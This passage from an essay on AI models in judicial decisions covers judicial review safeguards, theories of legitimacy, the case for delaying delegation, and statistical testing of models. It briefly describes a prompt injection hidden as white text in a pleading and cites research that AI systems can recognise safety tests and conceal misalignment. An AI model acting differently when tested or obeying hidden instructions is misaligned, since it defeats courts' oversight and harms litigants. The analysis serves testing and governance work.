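For morally contested cases, handing the question back to the judge is still the better default. If the model always answers, she cannot easily tell whether the answer came from parliament or from the model. She can still get much of the benefit of a concrete proposal if she can request one after recording her own view.

### What meaningful review would require

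The judge should form an *independent first view* by reading the central documents herself, not just the model's summary, and noting her provisional result before she sees a proposal. The study of Shenzhen described this order. None of the trials above compared judges who saw advice before forming a view with judges who saw it afterwards, so the argument for this safeguard relies on research on anchoring. The safeguard would also protect less if long use of a model had already changed her sense of hardship.

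The judge also needs *time*. Each Shenzhen judge handled 744 cases in 2025, or about three per working day, assuming 250 working days. If a court uses every hour that a model saves to handle more cases, judges will have no more time to check the drafts than they once had to write them. The court could instead reserve some of those hours for morally laden cases.

The aid should supply *reasons on both sides*. If it drafts only the case for a nine-month postponement, a judge who prefers three months has to write the opposing reasons herself. If it develops the cases for a long and a short postponement equally, she can change the result with little extra work. Drafts of equal length can still differ in quality, so she should check whether either one leaves out an argument that the parties made.

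Finally, the court should keep a *record of departures* from the advice and of the judges' first views. Suppose two judges each sign the model's proposed result in 94 of 100 cases. Before seeing the advice, the first judge had reached the same result as the model in 93 cases, and she changed her mind in one of the other seven. The second had reached the same result in 70 and changed her mind in 24 of the other 30. Both end up agreeing with the model equally often, but the second judge gave way in 80% of her disagreements with it. She may have had good reasons, such as a draft that cited a ruling she had overlooked, so the record should also include the judges' reasons for changing their minds.

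Judges' departures from an algorithm's advice also need checking. In the Virginia study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, such departures tended to mean longer sentences for Black people. A separate study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an address in another state, even though such an address predicted little.

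The record is safer with the people who test the model than with a court president. If a president used it to question judges who often disagree with the model, those judges would soon learn to agree. Testers can use it to look for cases in which several judges independently rejected the same kind of proposal.

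## Whether matching the right outcomes is enough for legitimacy

A model may one day decide every case, even the hard ones, as a faithful human official would. The sick tenant would get as many months as a conscientious judge would have given him, and sending the file to a human would not change the result. Some lawyers and philosophers think such a decision would still lack something, while others think the tenant would have no grounds left for complaint.

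They disagree about *legitimacy*, and Engel distinguishes two senses of the word. A decision is legitimate in the prescriptive sense if people have a duty to obey it, and in the descriptive sense if people accept it, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments.

### Who decides, how well and by what procedure

Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* rests on who decided and how they were chosen, so in a democracy it comes from the voters. *Output legitimacy* rests on how well a government solves problems. Defenders of the European Union relied on it when they answered complaints about the EU's weak link to voters by pointing to achievements such as the common market. *Throughput legitimacy* rests on how officials make and apply rules, including whether they hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals.

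A faithful model carries out the legislature's choices, which gives its decisions part of their input legitimacy. But nobody has appointed the model, so its decisions lack the chain of appointment in the German account of legitimacy, however faithful the model is.

Fidelity also does not guarantee good results. If a badly designed hardship clause led landlords to stop letting flats, a faithful model would still apply it. But Engel points out that many good laws achieve little because authorities lack the means to implement them, and that people become less willing to comply when they see others break the law unpunished. A cheap and faithful model could help with both problems.

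Output legitimacy is hardest to claim in morally contested cases. People can often agree that a backlog has shrunk, but they disagree about whether nine months is a good solution for the tenant and the landlady. The decision's authority then has to come mainly from who made it and how.

A model can reach the right outcome through an unfair procedure. The tenant might receive a letter that contains only the words "nine months". Or the landlady's lawyer might use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in her pleading that the model reads but the judge does not see. Engel describes this form of *prompt injection* as a risk that developers have not fully fixed. Even if the model ignored the instruction and reached the right result, the tenant could fairly object to a procedure that let one side address the decision-maker in secret.

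### Do people want a say or a result?

Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation*, tested how much people value having a say for its own sake. Participants in a laboratory earned money by doing a tedious task. The researchers asked them to pay 30% of it as tax, but did not check payments or punish anyone who paid less. The tax went to organisations on a list of ten, which deliberately included some that the participants, mostly students, were unlikely to support.

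By default, a random draw decided which organisation received the money. Participants could give up some of their earnings to switch to a regime in which their approval of the organisations counted. In one regime, the most popular organisation received everything. In another, the top three received a half, a third and a sixth of the money. In the last, every organisation received a share in proportion to its approvals.

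Participants were willing to pay to leave the random draw, and would pay most for the proportional regime. They had also guessed which organisations would be most popular, and a large majority expected the same two to win. Whether a participant was comfortable with the expected winners explained almost all of the willingness to pay. Participants were mainly willing to pay for a say when they expected to like the result, which Engel later described as using input legitimacy "as a technology to achieve output legitimacy".

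Participants paid substantially more tax when they had a say, and part of this increase remained after the researchers controlled for whether participants liked the expected winners. Having a say therefore seems to have value in itself, though less than the full increase suggests.

The participants were choosing where public money should go, as voters do, whereas the tenant wants someone to listen to him about his own illness. Their choices are therefore weak evidence that litigants care mainly about results.

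People can also accept a government as legitimate without doing what it asks. *Participatory budgeting* lets residents help decide how to spend public money. A field study of it, *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states*, found that participants came to see the government as more legitimate, and that this effect lasted, but found no overall effect on whether they paid their taxes. Supporters of the governing party became more compliant, and other participants became less compliant. The research centre IGC reports that in Sierra Leone, both supporters and opponents of the mayor's party thought better of the government after taking part.

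### Law as people reasoning with one another

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls bias and opacity "easy" problems because we can at least imagine how to solve them. The "hard" problem is whether a machine-written text can have the authority of law, even if the machine reproduces human legal reasoning perfectly.

One argument that matching the right outcomes is not enough starts from the claim that law gets its authority from people giving reasons to one another. Avery traces this idea to Jürgen Habermas, for whom a legal norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion, and to Frank Pasquale, who sees due process as communication between persons. The second claim is that a model can produce a conclusion and written reasons, but cannot take part in this exchange or vouch for what it has written. If both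 claims are true, even a correct ruling by a model lacks part of what gives law its authority.

Avery imagines a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court. A model processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and returns the right answer. But she had been promised a hearing in which a responsible person would listen to her and explain how her arguments affected the decision.

Legal positivists can reply that a text is law if an authorised procedure produced it, whoever wrote the words. Avery accepts that this may settle whether the ruling is valid, but not whether the people it governs will regard it as legitimate. Part of the argument therefore depends on how people react, which experiments can help determine.

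Another reply is that much public administration is routine. Nobody deliberates with a driver at a red traffic light, and an official doesn't discuss reasons with a voter when checking his date of birth. If every application of the law required fresh human deliberation, much ordinary administration would already lack authority. In such cases parliament has already deliberated, and a faithful model leaves that deliberation intact.

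This reply works less well for the hardship clause. Parliament left the weighing to the courts, so the arguments of tenants, landlords and judges are a large part of the public discussion about how much hardship is too much. Avery cites W. B. Gallie's idea of *essentially contested concepts*, such as justice and democracy, whose meaning depends on continuing argument. If a model settled each case silently, that argument could stop, even if each decision closely matched what a judge would have decided.

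### Does a moral judgment need someone behind it?

Joshua Davis, whose work Avery discusses, raises a different objection. When legal rules do not settle a case, a judge has to make a moral judgment. Davis argues that this requires a first-person standpoint, meaning that the judge can treat a reason as her own, endorse it and answer for it. He thinks models lack this standpoint, so they can only imitate moral judgment.

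John Searle's *Chinese room* illustrates the difference. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and follows an English rulebook for matching incoming Chinese characters with outgoing ones. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand any of the messages.

Philosophers dispute how much a model's lack of consciousness matters. Daniel Dennett suggested that human consciousness may be a kind of illusion, which would make a model's lack of it less of a defect. Avery answers that humans at least experience the illusion and accept praise and blame, but acknowledges that a model might be conscious without our knowing.

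The faithful-agent standard supports a reply that does not depend on what consciousness is. A faithful judge often has to act on reasons she does not endorse, as when she enforces a strict deadline she thinks is cruel. Her own endorsement matters more under the hardship clause, because that clause depends on her judgment.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks we should judge an AI judge by its opinions rather than by its internal workings. In his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, he proposed that experts compare a program's opinions with those of human judges, without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions were at least as good as the average judge's, he saw no objection in principle to letting it decide cases. We cannot look inside a human judge's mind either, and the parties are affected by what she writes and orders.

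Before a court could use Volokh's test to establish fidelity, the panel would also have to check the program's outcomes and whether they changed when the law changed. In the Strasbourg experiment, good reasons were only weak evidence of a correct prediction, so a panel that rewards persuasive opinions could approve a program that often gets the result wrong.

Paar (2026) doubts that AI could ever do a judge's work, because it lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. Paar regards these as differences in kind that better models will not remove. If that is right, the perfect model imagined here is impossible. But the claim that models cannot match judges' decisions is a prediction, and test results can contradict it.

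*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) instead sets out an objection that does not depend on the AI making mistakes. Even if nobody could tell an AI judge's work from a human's, the AI would lack a "normative rationale", so people should not delegate judging to it. A defender of Volokh can ask why the tenant is worse off if he receives the same order with the same reasons.

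### What a judge owes the person in front of her

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives an answer based on dignity. It starts from Stephen Darwall's idea of *recognition respect*, the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. A judge also has duties to the particular people in her courtroom. When a decision will change someone's life, respect requires her to "bear the moral weight" of it. Even if the decision is correct, she must understand what it means for this person, endorse it and take responsibility for it.

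Susienka argues that a model cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. So if a model orders the sick tenant to leave, it denies him something he deserves, even if every judge in the country would have given the same order. The court also harms itself by delegating the decision. Judges who must face the people they evict or imprison keep asking whether the law is right, and Susienka fears that people will lose this habit if they hand such decisions to models.

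She adds that a model judges people by statistics about others who resemble them in limited respects. That objection applies more to risk scores than to language models, which can read the tenant's whole file and respond to details that no category covers. A language model's response still depends on patterns in its training data, just as a judge's response depends partly on the cases she has seen.

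Human judges do not always give people the attention that Susienka describes. In an overloaded court, the tenant may get only a signature from a judge who barely remembers his name. A country with too few judges may have to choose between a model's decision this month and a human's decision years from now, and making a sick man wait for years also shows him little respect. Personal attention can also hurt people when the judge is prejudiced. In the Social Security office that Coglianese described, the result seems to have depended on which judge heard the case, so consistency would probably have helped many applicants more than personal attention did.

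Susienka anticipates some of this. She replies that treating everybody alike is not the same as recognising anybody. She allows that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but claims that something is lost even then. She limits the proposed right to a human decision to some high-stakes cases and wants the public to decide which ones. Most routine administration, such as renewing a parking permit, would be unaffected because nobody needs to bear the moral weight of those decisions. The right would probably cover an order that makes a sick man leave his home.

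### Courts that learn to see people differently

The objections so far concern individual decisions. Van Grunsven (2026) argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that courts may also change how a society sees the people who come before them.

Van Grunsven begins by observing that people often fail to see others fully as persons. For a long time, many misread the movements and expressions of autistic people as meaningless symptoms. But people can gradually learn to see better, an idea she takes from the philosopher Iris Murdoch. Van Grunsven thinks law at its best helps people learn this. The Americans with Disabilities Act gave disabled people access to shared public spaces, where others could meet them. In court, a judge has to pay attention to a particular person whom no general description fully captures. She fears that AI will disrupt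 this learning.

Suppose a tenant has an autistic son who depends on the familiar layout of his home. Earlier courts treated a child's distress at moving as an ordinary inconvenience. A judge who meets the boy realises that moving would be catastrophic for him, and she is the first to count it as serious hardship. A model that matched faithful officials in every case would reach the same decision. But testers compare models with past rulings, made before anyone had noticed the problem, so a model could pass every test and still repeat the earlier courts' mistake.

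Law has also taught people to see others as less than human. Van Grunsven mentions the Nuremberg Laws and acknowledges that even modern legal systems have excluded marginalised groups. She thinks AI might sometimes help. Her earlier work shows that when non-speaking autistic people began to use communication devices, others found it easier to recognise their rich inner lives. A model trained on thousands of accounts by autistic people might identify a hardship that a judge had never encountered.

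A supporter of the faithful-agent standard could also object that moral progress is the legislature's job. But legislators often learn from court cases that a law has effects they did not foresee. If judges stopped meeting the people affected, legislators might learn of these effects later or not at all.

### Private power behind a public decision

If a model's decisions always match those of a faithful official, the developer's values seem to make no difference. Even if the company trained the model on undisclosed feedback, the tenant gets the same nine months a judge would have given him.

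Even if a model reached the right outcomes, the company that controls it would still have the power to change them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, argue that a servant with a kind master is not free, because the master could stop being kind. Similarly, a court depends on the company if its decisions are faithful to the legislator only as long as the company leaves the model alone.

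Susienka describes how such a design choice can stay hidden. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Google had added hidden instructions to avoid stereotyped pictures of groups such as scientists. The public noticed because the historical error was obvious. A hidden instruction that made a model slightly more sympathetic to landlords would be harder to notice, because it would lead only to a few more evictions.

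Engel points out that governments have always used technology that private people invented for other purposes. Gutenberg built his printing press to make money, and nobody thinks this gave him power over the laws that others printed. But unlike a press, a model that fills in an open standard affects what the law requires.

A state could reduce its dependence by requiring disclosure, keeping a fixed copy of a tested model or developing its own. Engel warns that even a model under full democratic control could shift power within the state. Because models can handle very detailed rules, lawmakers might specify how many months each illness justifies instead of leaving this to those who apply the law. That would strengthen parliament's control but leave less room for circumstances it had not foreseen.

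### Does AI weaken the moral authority of law?

The legal philosopher Donald Regan wrote that law has a "halo", meaning that people often feel they ought to respect a law even if they disagree with it. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) used a survey and two experiments to test whether AI weakens this halo.

In the experiment on judgments, participants read about a court deciding what a statute allowed people to do in a public park. The judges worked alone in one version and used AI for legal research in another. In a third, AI did the research and wrote the opinion, and the court merely approved it. The ruling's text was identical in all three.

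When AI had done both tasks, participants gave the ruling significantly less moral authority. They also thought it less able to shape people's moral beliefs and less connected to what society considers acceptable. Using AI only for research had a similar but smaller effect. The experiment on statutes showed the same pattern.

In earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, a human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness. This need not conflict with Avery's results, because people can consider a procedure fair and still feel less moral respect for the ruling. Avery acknowledges in his 2026 essay that his evidence comes from a small number of surveys, with modest samples and few jurisdictions.

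Engel cites a 2026 study by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach, *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, which found that people see public decisions as fairer when they come with reasons, and that giving reasons narrows the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions. This is encouraging for throughput legitimacy, but people would probably be just as reassured by reasons that were not the actual basis for the decision.

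Avery illustrates what a missing halo might mean with two apples that look and taste the same. If one of them gave people no sense that it was food, he thinks a reasonable observer might conclude that it was not really an apple. But people in his experiments reacted to what they had been told about the ruling's origin, not to the ruling itself. Similarly, someone who loses her appetite on hearing that an apple grew in a laboratory learns about her own attitudes, but perhaps nothing about the apple.

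Public reactions can also be unjust. If a survey found that people granted less moral authority to rulings written by women, that would not justify barring women from being judges. Opponents of AI judges therefore need an argument for why people are right to care who wrote a ruling, such as Susienka's argument from dignity.

Public approval would not prove that it is legitimate for models to decide, either. Participants in the fairness experiments were satisfied with even minimal human review. Engel notes that governments try to manage how citizens perceive them and could use AI to tailor messages to each person, which might increase trust without improving their decisions. In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with AI. She suspects that this reflects distrust between people as much as confidence in machines.

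Perceptions still matter in practice. Engel cites research by Tom Tyler showing that people's willingness to obey the law depends above all on how they feel the authorities have treated them. If a court loses respect, more tenants and landlords may ignore its orders, even correct ones.

Avery's results also give courts an incentive to hide their use of AI, because the same ruling lost authority only when people knew how the court had produced it. A court that hid its use of AI might keep its authority, but the tenant could then not ask what the model had contributed or challenge that contribution on appeal.

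## The argument for waiting until alignment has been shown

Courts and authorities need a legal basis before they hand a decision to a model, so the legislator must decide when to provide one. Engel and colleagues recommend that the legislator not authorise models to influence morally laden cases until their decisions have been shown to be roughly in line with the normative convictions of democratically legitimated institutions. They would require a new test for every new version. If a test raised doubts, they would keep models out of these cases until methods stronger than prompting reliably aligned them with those convictions.

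The recommendation covers advice as well as full delegation. A tool that proposes nine months for the sick tenant would have to be shown to be aligned even if a judge signs the order, whereas transcription software would not. Engel and colleagues accept some use of models in courts, and they think each legal task needs its own assessment.

### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on four claims:

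- Contested value choices in legal cases belong to democratically authorised institutions.
- Models bring value tendencies of their own to such cases.
- These tendencies may differ from the institutions' convictions, and users cannot find out from the documentation whether they do.
- Instructions and human review do not reliably correct the difference.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about authority, although parliaments often leave value choices to the courts. Courts have made such choices even about life and death. Engel and colleagues cite *United States v. Holmes* (1842), where an American court accepted that immediate mortal danger can justify killing an innocent person, and *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), where English judges refused to weigh one life against another. Both courts had a mandate to decide, which nobody has given to a software company.

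There is good evidence that models have value tendencies, but less evidence of how much these matter in ordinary law. The experiments tested models on trolley problems, forum disputes, contracts and war crimes, and none measured how a model weighs a sick tenant's interests against those of a landlady's son.

Documentation has improved since the GPT models that Engel and colleagues tested. Kolt and colleagues mention the "constitution" Anthropic has published for its models and OpenAI's "model spec", but add that key decisions about such documents are often opaque. A court can learn from these documents what the developer intended, but it still has to test what the model does.

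The claim about correction is the weakest. GPT-o3-mini obeyed the ban on trading lives, Gemini followed opposite instructions, and nobody has tried to teach a leading model a hardship clause using decided cases. Human review might also catch more errors than critics fear. But supporters of waiting need only claim that correction is unreliable, and no experiment has yet shown that a model reliably balances two legal interests as instructed.

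### From doubt to delay

Even if all four claims are true, they show only that delegating is risky, and waiting is risky too. Suppose judges depart from the legislator's choices in 8% of hardship cases and a model would do so in 5%. In a country with 10,000 such cases a year, each year of waiting would then lead to 300 more wrong decisions.

Supporters of waiting can answer that nobody knows before a test whether the model's error rate is 5% or 30%. A model's errors may also do more damage because they are likely to favour the same side in every court. Waiting is also easier to reverse than delegating. A legislator can stop waiting at any time, but a court that has replaced half its clerks with a model cannot easily return to the old system.

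The argument for waiting depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. In public law, whoever wants to exercise power normally has to show that they are entitled to it, so the burden falls on those who want to use the model. Someone who cares only about results would choose whichever option probably causes less harm, and might accept a promising model before its alignment has been fully shown.

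During the delay, researchers can test models on closed cases without affecting anyone. If nobody pays for these tests, the wait has no end. A legislator that decides to wait should therefore fund the tests and set a date for reviewing the results.

### Judges as the standard of comparison

Nobody tests judges for alignment before appointing them, and their decisions can differ widely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another in the same building.

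A clerk assigned the cases at random, so the two judges probably had similar caseloads. If they had decided the same cases at these rates, they would have disagreed in at least 83% of them. If each case had one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 83%, so one of them must have been wrong in at least 41.5% of cases, an error rate at which a model would fail any serious test.

The differences between judges have persisted. According to TRAC, an American research project that publishes court data, judges in New York denied between 9.5% and 91.6% of asylum applications in 2007. In the six years to August 2025, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), New York judges granted between 2.6% and 92.4%, and San Francisco judges between 4.8% and 97.1%. These ranges include applicants of all nationalities, so differences in caseload explain some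 of the variation.

Some influences on judges have nothing to do with the case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research on asylum in which approving one application made a judge less likely to approve the next. A model that receives each file in a fresh session has no previous case to react to. But the same paper lists biases in models that evaluate texts, such as favouring an option because of its position or length.

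Engel and colleagues rely on institutions, such as statutes and appeals, to keep judges faithful. The asylum figures suggest that these can fail for decades. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject quotas for judges and recommend better training and more effective, independent appeals. Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, compares asylum with disability benefits, where attempts at reform have had an "unhappy history". Caputo points out that a known fault in an algorithm is sometimes easier to correct than one in a human decision-maker.

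However, wide disagreement among judges does not make a model faithful. If the Miami court replaced all its judges with a model that decided like the strictest of them, outcomes would no longer depend on which judge heard the case, but nearly every Colombian applicant would lose. Even where researchers can measure errors, algorithms do not always do better than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail study in which a statistical model outperformed judges where the judges made systematic mistakes. In another study, a risk tool misclassified defendants more often than judges did on their own and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail.

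The human baseline can also change quickly. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 immigration judges were dismissed or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021–2026, three quarters became stricter, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. Different caseloads and new policies may explain part of the increase. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* says the president removed judges with high grant rates, which gives the executive a way to affect immigration policy without going through Congress.

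A model that matched the judges of 2021 would therefore look far too generous in 2026, even though neither group's grant rate shows what Congress wanted. Judges' decisions still show how much inconsistency a legal system already tolerates, and it would be unreasonable to demand near perfection from a model while accepting the Miami figures from people. But the better response to both problems is more testing, including tests of how consistent the courts are.

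### The cost of a slow court

The stakes of waiting are also clear in the immigration courts, where just over 600 judges have millions of cases to decide, according to the Washington Examiner. LexisNexis reported that the asylum backlog alone had reached 771,236 cases by October 2022.

Delay favours one party over the other. If the court takes a year to decide the eviction case, the tenant keeps his flat for that year and the landlady's son keeps sleeping on the sofa. In an asylum case, someone with a strong claim may spend the same year unable to plan a life. Engel points out that when a state cannot enforce its laws properly, the failure often affects some groups more than others.

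These drawbacks count most against a blanket ban. Under the narrower recommendation, models could still transcribe hearings, sort files and check deadlines, which would leave judges more time for cases that require moral judgment. How much of the backlog this would clear is uncertain, especially in asylum law, where many cases depend on contested judgments about credibility and danger.

Deciding more cases does not always improve access to justice. In June 2026, American immigration judges decided more than 14,000 asylum cases, close to a record, and granted asylum to 771 people. These numbers alone do not show whether the judges applied the law correctly.

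### How close is close enough?

"Roughly in line" sets no threshold, so a vendor could claim that 90% agreement is enough while a tenants' association demands 99.9%. Kolt and colleagues include the required level of assurance, which ranges from statistical targets to formal guarantees, among the choices that designers of law-abiding AI must make. Nobody could formally guarantee that a model weighs hardship correctly without first defining hardship formally, so a court would have to use a statistical target. That target determines how many people may receive a wrong decision, so the legislator should set or at least approve it.

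One option is to require that a model agree with people as often as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used this approach for models that grade written answers, not legal cases. It measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Two judges who each postpone eviction in 70% of files would agree by chance in 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree in 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.76. The human graders in *Judge's Verdict* reached 0.801. Of 54 models, 36 passed a simpler correlation test, but only 27 of those also passed the kappa comparison.

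This threshold works poorly for morally laden cases because it falls as judges disagree more. On the Miami standard, almost any model would pass. A court could use human agreement to set a realistic target for well-understood cases, but it would also need a minimum that does not fall when judges are inconsistent.

A low overall error rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. For example, suppose a model is tested on 300 eviction files, 15 of which concern tenants with a severe mental illness, and its only errors are in 3 of those 15. Its overall error rate is 1%, but its error rate for these tenants is 20%. Even if it had made no errors in the 15 files, its true error rate for this group could still be as high as 18%. The testers therefore need a large enough sample from each group that the law especially protects, even if they have to collect files from several courts.

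### When a model recognises the test

Kolt and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems can recognise when developers are testing their safety, and that some have at times concealed their misalignment. That research did not concern legal files, but a model that can tell a test file from a real one may decide the two differently. A perfect test score would then be weak evidence of how the model would behave in court.

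Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using real closed files, including their scanned letters and irrelevant attachments, and running them through the same software as live cases. They can also compare the test results with an audit of ordinary cases once the court is using the model. Suppose a model makes no errors in 300 test files and nine in 300 comparable live ones. If it behaved the same way in both, each error would be equally likely to fall in either batch, so the chance of all nine falling in the live batch would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. The court would have good reason to suspend the model, whether it had recognised the test or had only met unfamiliar cases.

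No such check can prove that a model never detects when it is being tested. This is a reason to keep auditing after approval, but not to wait for certainty, since no test will provide it.

### Is there anything to test against?

A deeper problem is that the required proof may be impossible. If the authorised institutions have settled convictions about hardship, parliament can write them into a rule, such as three months for a moderate lung disease and a year for a severe one. The case then needs no contested value judgment, so proof of alignment is unnecessary. If their convictions are not settled, there is no right answer with which to compare the model's. On this reasoning, alignment could never be shown in such cases, and the wait for proof would never end.

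But people can agree about cases without being able to write a rule that decides them. Nearly every judge would give a dying tenant another month and refuse a year to a healthy tenant who just finds moving inconvenient. Writing a rule that gave the right answer in all the cases between these two would be much harder. Testers can therefore use agreed cases as a benchmark even where the legislator had good reason to choose an open standard.

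Precedents are the most obvious source of such cases. If a court granted nine months to a tenant with heart disease, a faithful model should give at least as much to a sicker tenant in otherwise the same position. Twenty rulings allow up to 190 comparisons, though these are not independent. The published rulings may be in the model's training data, so testers should alter the facts. Precedents also fail as a benchmark where courts contradict one another. This happened between two legal systems in *Holmes* and *Dudley and Stephens*, and among the Miami judges in a single building.

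*Citizens' panels* could fill some of the gaps. Kolt and colleagues describe projects that have drawn principles for AI from public deliberation. For the hardship clause, a hundred randomly chosen citizens could hear from tenants, landlords and doctors and then decide sample cases, including kinds that no court has yet faced. Their answers would reflect more thought than answers to a survey. But unless parliament gives a panel the authority to determine what a statute requires, a court could treat its answers only as evidence of public convictions.

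*Test cases set by parliament* would have the clearest authority. There is a precedent in the Indian Penal Code of 1860, which illustrated many of its sections with short examples of how they apply. A parliament could adopt fifty sample cases along with the hardship clause. Members who cannot agree on a principle may still agree on an outcome, or at least on a range, such as three to nine months. But votes on individual cases could contradict one another, and parties could bargain over them as they do over any other text. Vendors could train their models on the published examples, so an independent body would have to write unpublished variations for the test.

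Even combined, these sources don't give testers an agreed answer for every case. Suppose nine experienced judges independently decide 200 cases, and at least eight of them agree on 120. Testers can score a model's decisions on those 120, but on the other 80 they can check only whether the model stays within the range of the judges' answers, ignores irrelevant facts and tells the judge that the question is open.

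For cases like these 80, the objection is right, because nobody can show that one particular answer is aligned. Parliament left the choice among answers within the range to the judge, and if a model chooses instead, the decision passes to whoever shaped the model's tendencies. That is so even if every answer within the range is equally faithful, as a supporter of earlier use might argue. Until the authorised institutions settle such questions, a model could at most set out the arguments on both sides.

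### A test with numbers

A court wants to know how often a model would depart from the answer the law requires. Even if the model makes no mistakes in the test, the true rate may be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no departures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one for which this chance is 5%:

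*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. It works for more than about 30 cases. If a model follows the law in all of 60 cases, we can be 95% confident that it departs from the law in under 5% of cases. With 300 such cases, we can be equally confident that the rate is under 1%.

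A test that allows no mistakes can fail good models. The table shows how a model with a true departure rate of 1% would do on such a test.

| Independent cases | Departures allowed | Claim the test supports | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | under 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | under 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | under 5% | 87% |
| 300 | 0 | under 1% | 5% |

A test of 124 cases that permits two departures protects the court as well as a test of 60 cases that permits none, and it rejects far fewer good models. The court must set the number of cases in advance, because testers who keep adding cases until the result looks good can make a bad model pass.

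Repeated answers do not count as additional cases. If a model answers each of 60 files 100 times, the court has 6,000 answers but only 60 files. Treating the answers as independent would wrongly lower the bound from 5% to 0.05%. The 2025 trolley experiment used 41 vignettes, so even if they had been independent and every answer had been right, they could have supported a bound of only about 7%.

Researchers often overlook that a model's repeated answers to the same items are not independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites a finding from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that when a model answers the same items repeatedly, properly calculated standard errors can be more than three times those usually reported. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an error three times as large means that 900 answers contain only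 about as much information as 100 independent ones.

The testers should draw the cases at random from those in which the court plans to use the model, since good results in disputes about illness are weak evidence of how it will handle disputes over a child's schooling. Experienced judges should decide the required answers before anyone runs the model. The testers should also run a reversal test, in which the model decides a second set of at least 60 cases under an amended law that requires different results.

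A court should have people decide whether a model has departed from the law, including in its written reasons, and use other models at most to find answers worth checking. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested model graders on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three model graders agreed with one another on how comprehensive an answer was far more than three human graders did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the models' scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus. The human graders differed on exact scores but ranked the three tested set-ups in the same order.

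The upper bound is the model's worst plausible error rate, not its expected one. If every rate were equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 60 clean cases would be 1/62, or 1.6%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decisions become incoherent when people mix different ways of assessing risk. A court would make this mistake if it compared the model's worst plausible rate of 5% with an average rate of 3% for judges and concluded that the judges were better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about a risk rather than relying on a cautious bound. For example, 60 clean cases should reassure the court less if earlier versions of the model ignored instructions to balance.

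### Testing every new version

Engel and colleagues want a new test for each version of a model because vendors improve their models for the general market, and a change that helps most customers could make a model unsuitable for a court. The same reasoning supports a new test when a court changes the model's standing instructions, the collection of rulings it searches, or the law itself.

Comparing the old and new versions file by file shows more than comparing their averages. Both might make three errors in 300 files, but if the errors are in different files, six tenants would get a different result after the update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for such comparisons. The researchers compare two samples from the same model to see how much its answers vary by chance, and decide in advance how large a difference they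 will treat as negligible. They also count different wordings of one question as a single unit. A court could also include a model deliberately instructed to favour landlords, to check that the test detects the bias.

Frequent retesting makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance. A model with a true departure rate of 5% has only a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 cases without a mistake. But if a vendor submits 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 61%. The testing body should therefore record every attempt and require stronger evidence after repeated failures. It should also keep its files secret and replace some of them each time, so that vendors cannot train on the answers.

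### Other policies

An outright prohibition would be easier to enforce than a threshold and would satisfy those who think a machine should never make such decisions, however well it performs. But it would also rule out benefits that a test might later confirm. Many judges already use AI, so a ban on advice might lead some to hide their use, and nobody could then audit it. A narrower ban is more plausible. Parliament could require humans to make final decisions that have grave consequences, whatever the test results, and still allow models to assist with the rest.

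Using AI only in uncontested cases would bring savings sooner and best fits the recommendation of Engel and colleagues, but somebody has to sort the cases. If a model classifies the sick tenant's file as a routine expiry of a lease, his hardship has already been dismissed. A court could reduce this risk by admitting only types of case that parliament has listed, such as those about calculating a statutory deadline, and by letting either party, without giving reasons, insist on a judge.

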